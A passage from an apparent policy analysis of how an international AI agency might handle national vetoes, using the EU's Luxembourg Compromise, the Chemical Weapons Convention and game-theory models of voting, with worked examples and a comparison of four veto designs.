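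The best way to protect inspections from an informal veto is to keep them out of ordinary votes. The treaty could make some inspections automatic, so that members voted only on changes to the rules. Or it could require a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to call off a challenge inspection by a three-quarters majority, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part. An informal veto could not block an inspection under such a rule, because members who refused to vote would let it go ahead.

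The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they can accept such a rule in some fields. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and giving up chemical weapons was probably a much smaller sacrifice for the two countries than giving up advanced AI would be. If the AI treaty barred members from blocking inspections by claiming a vital interest, it would also remove the protection that a hesitant power wanted most.

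Secrecy makes claims of vital interest harder to judge. Suppose an American data centre trains both a commercial model and a military one. To explain why it opposed an inspection, the American government would have to tell the other members, including China, about the military work. Scher and colleagues warn that verification under their draft treaty could leak sensitive information. Triolo expects the American-Chinese incident channel to last only if the two sides can protect such information.

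The United States could give its reasons in confidence to a few members it trusted, and they could tell the rest whether the claim was serious. Allies already share secrets this way. But China would have little reason to accept their word, and if it joined the group it would learn the secret. A state could avoid revealing the secret by describing the interest in general terms, such as "military use", but it could then make the same claim about almost any large data centre.

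Talks that continue until everyone agrees could also be too slow for an AI agency. When Britain held up new farm prices for months in 1982, farmers could go on selling at the old prices. An AI agency might have to act on a new danger within weeks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rules installed on AI chips might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and that later rules might have to expire sooner if AI development sped up.

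The agency could apply a temporary measure during the talks, as the Commission did after Germany blocked the cut in cereal prices in 1985. This would limit the danger of delay, but it would also weaken the veto. In the 1985 case, German farmers got the lower price anyway. If the United States or China expected temporary restrictions to last, it would see little protection in the veto, so the measure would need an end date that the agency could not keep extending by majority vote.

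### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

A state that has joined may still disobey when it loses a vote, as some governments did over refugee relocation after 2015. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule suits an organisation that cannot force its members to comply. They had set out the model in a working paper, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003). It makes these assumptions:

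- The members face an endless series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to act together.
- Joint action succeeds only if every member takes part.
- Some members gain from each action and others lose. Each knows only its own position, and nobody can predict which side it will be on next time.
- After voting, each member decides for itself whether to carry out the decision.
- If any member disobeys, the others stop cooperating for good.

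Under unanimity nobody has a reason to disobey, because the members act only when all of them gain. Under majority rule, the losing member compares what it would save by disobeying now with what it would gain from future cooperation. It complies if:

*d* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × *U*

Here *d* is the loss a member would avoid by disobeying, and *U* is a member's average gain from each decision. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next decision matters compared with the present one. It is higher if governments are patient and stable, and if the organisation takes decisions often.

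A small example shows when unanimity is better. Take three states, each equally likely to favour or oppose an action, independently of the others. If they act, a state in favour gains 6 and a state against loses 4. All three are in favour one time in eight, and exactly two are in favour three times in eight. In the second situation the total gain is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, or 8/3 per state. The average gains are therefore:

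Majority rule: (1/8 × 6) + (3/8 × 8/3) = 1.75

Unanimity: 1/8 × 6 = 0.75

Majority rule is worth more than twice as much as unanimity if the outvoted state complies. It complies when 4 ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × 1.75, which requires δ of at least about 0.70. If δ is lower, the outvoted state disobeys, the joint action fails, and the states can do no better than unanimity.

Raising the required majority does not solve this. A state that loses under a three-quarters rule gains just as much by disobeying as one that loses under a two-thirds rule. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that members should choose either the majority rule that gives the largest average gain or unanimity, not a threshold between them. A high threshold might still persuade a state to join an AI agency, because the state would lose less often, but it would not make the state more willing to obey when it lost.

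The model comes closest to the Luxembourg Compromise when some decisions matter more than others. If δ is 0.8 in the example, future cooperation is worth 4 × 1.75 = 7, so a state would accept a loss of 4 but not a loss of 9. If losses as large as 9 are so rare that they barely change the value of cooperation, the members do best to decide the questions that could cause them by unanimity and the rest by majority.

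But Maggi and Morelli assume that everyone can see which decisions have high stakes. Under the 1966 text, each state could call its own interest vital. If states exaggerated freely, the members would soon return to unanimity on everything. Secrecy would make exaggeration more likely in an AI agency than in agriculture, where every minister could see the price of wheat.

Other parts of the model fit AI less well. In the model, countries don't know which side of future votes they will be on, but the United States and China can already guess for many of them. The model also requires everyone to take part. That is realistic for these two, since a limit on advanced training would achieve little if either ignored it, but not for every small member. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more believable punishment than ending all cooperation, but expelling the United States from an AI agency would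 free it from the rules it had broken.

The discount factor might also be low. A government that expected the first country with superintelligent AI to dominate the others would have little reason to give up its chance of being first for the sake of later cooperation. It might comply with dozens of minor decisions and then disobey the most important one.

In their closing remarks, Maggi and Morelli expect that when members have unequal power, the best system would sometimes give a veto only to the more powerful ones, because a state with less to lose from a break-up is harder to hold to a majority decision. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) studies a related model and finds that, under some conditions, the best voting weights resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations. Both papers lend more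 support to written vetoes for the United States and China, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, than to an informal veto that any member can claim.

### How much the agency would lose to vetoes

The Luxembourg veto was open to every member, and each new user added to the number of blocked decisions. Suppose five states each block 8% of an agency's decisions, independently of one another. A decision gets past one of them with probability 0.92, so the share blocked by at least one is:

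1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34, or about 34%.

Two states that each blocked 8% of proposals independently would together block about 15%, and ten would block about 57%. Five states would block only 8% if they always objected to the same proposals, and 40% if their objections never overlapped.

Blocked decisions make the agency less worth joining. If the hesitant state with an expected benefit of 10 is one of the five, the other four would block about 28% of decisions. If its benefit fell in proportion, to about 7.2, *q* would have to exceed 0.64 instead of 0.5. Extending the veto to everyone would therefore raise the level of protection that each member needed.

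The 8% is a guess, and economic models differ on how freely states would block. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) study bargaining in which two members privately know how well they would do if talks failed. Under unanimity, each has a reason to reject the first offer to appear hard to satisfy. Under majority rule this can backfire, because the proposer can leave out whichever member seems to demand more. The proposer therefore has to offer more to reach agreement under unanimity, and talks are more likely to fail.

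*A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) shows how a veto can encourage restraint. In its example, three members face two kinds of proposal, and chance decides who wins and who loses each time. With the first kind, one member gains 5, another gains 1, and the third loses 3. With the second, one member gains 5 and the other two lose 1 each. Everyone gains in the long run if all proposals pass, but selfish voting would block every proposal under unanimity and only the second kind under simple majority. Members therefore have more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation when each has a veto than when a simple majority decides.

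If four in five proposals are of the first kind, the members can keep passing every proposal under unanimity when δ is at least 0.75. Under simple majority, δ must be at least about 0.83, because a member who votes selfishly can still count on proposals of the first kind passing. When δ is 0.8, the members can therefore keep passing every proposal under unanimity but not under simple majority.

Members can see one another's gains and losses in Macé and Treibich's model but not in Piazolo and Vanberg's. Members of an AI agency would keep military secrets from one another, so they would probably have a stronger incentive to exaggerate than to show restraint.

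### Four designs compared

An agency could leave the veto entirely to custom or add a procedure for using it.

| Design | What an objecting state does | Protection it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practice | Asks the others not to vote | Depends on their goodwill each time | Nobody knows in advance which claims will succeed |
| Stated reasons | Explains the interest, then asks the others not to vote | Much the same, unless the reasons alone stop the vote | Secrets, and reasons that nobody can check |
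| Seconding | Finds a fixed number of other members to support the claim | Certain once it has enough seconders | Powerful states can buy or press for support |
| Referral to leaders | Suspends the vote until a deadline | A delay, or a full veto if the leaders must all agree | A dangerous gap while the leaders talk |

An unwritten veto practice is the easiest kind to start but the hardest to present to a legislature. It worked in Europe among ministers who met often and expected to need one another's help. American and Chinese officials would be less able to rely on such relationships with each other, though each side might have them with friendly governments.

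Requiring a state to give reasons for a veto makes it embarrassing to claim a vital interest over something trivial. The requirement does little else if the state itself decides whether its reasons are good enough, as it does for foreign policy decisions under Article 31(2). In an AI agency, governments would also find it hardest to give reasons when protecting the military interests they consider most vital.

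Seconding deals better with secrecy, since a state could explain itself in confidence to the members whose support it wanted. The number of seconders required matters a great deal. If each of the eight smaller members in the 20-vote agency would second an American claim with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least two seconders would be about 74%, and the chance of finding at least three about 45%. If the United States needed *q* to exceed 0.5, it would join if the rule required two seconders but stay out if it required three.

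The European cases suggest that requiring three supporters for a veto claim would have filtered claims better than requiring two. Britain had two supporters in 1982 and Germany had five in 1985, so a requirement of two would have let both claims through, while three would have stopped Britain's. But the United States and China have more to offer a small member than Britain had, including access to chips, and allies tend to act together, so the number of supporters would reflect a power's influence at least as much as the strength of its case.

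Any of these designs could also limit how often a state made a claim. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed, with the European Union in mind, that committee members could save a vote from one meeting for a later one, and so use their votes where they cared most. A state with a vital interest could still lose if its opponents had saved more votes, so a fixed number of claims, perhaps two every five years, would protect it better. Maggi and Morelli warn that saved votes would tempt members to vote against proposals they supported. A limit on claims would have a different flaw, since a state with an unused claim might use it shortly before it expired.

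Referral to leaders suits disputes that officials cannot settle. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The two countries might also use the new incident channel for a dispute over an agency rule, although the other members would be left out. As in the EU, the protection that referral gave a country would depend on whether a vote could be held after the deadline. If every leader had to agree first, the United States and China would have the written veto that the informal practice was supposed to replace.

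The agency would also have to decide which rule applied while the leaders discussed an objection. It could, for example, apply a new training limit to everyone for 60 days, then let it lapse unless the leaders renewed it. The objecting power would lose two months of training, and no more unless its leader consented. Other members would have those two months to respond to the danger, after which they would have to persuade the objecting power to accept the limit.
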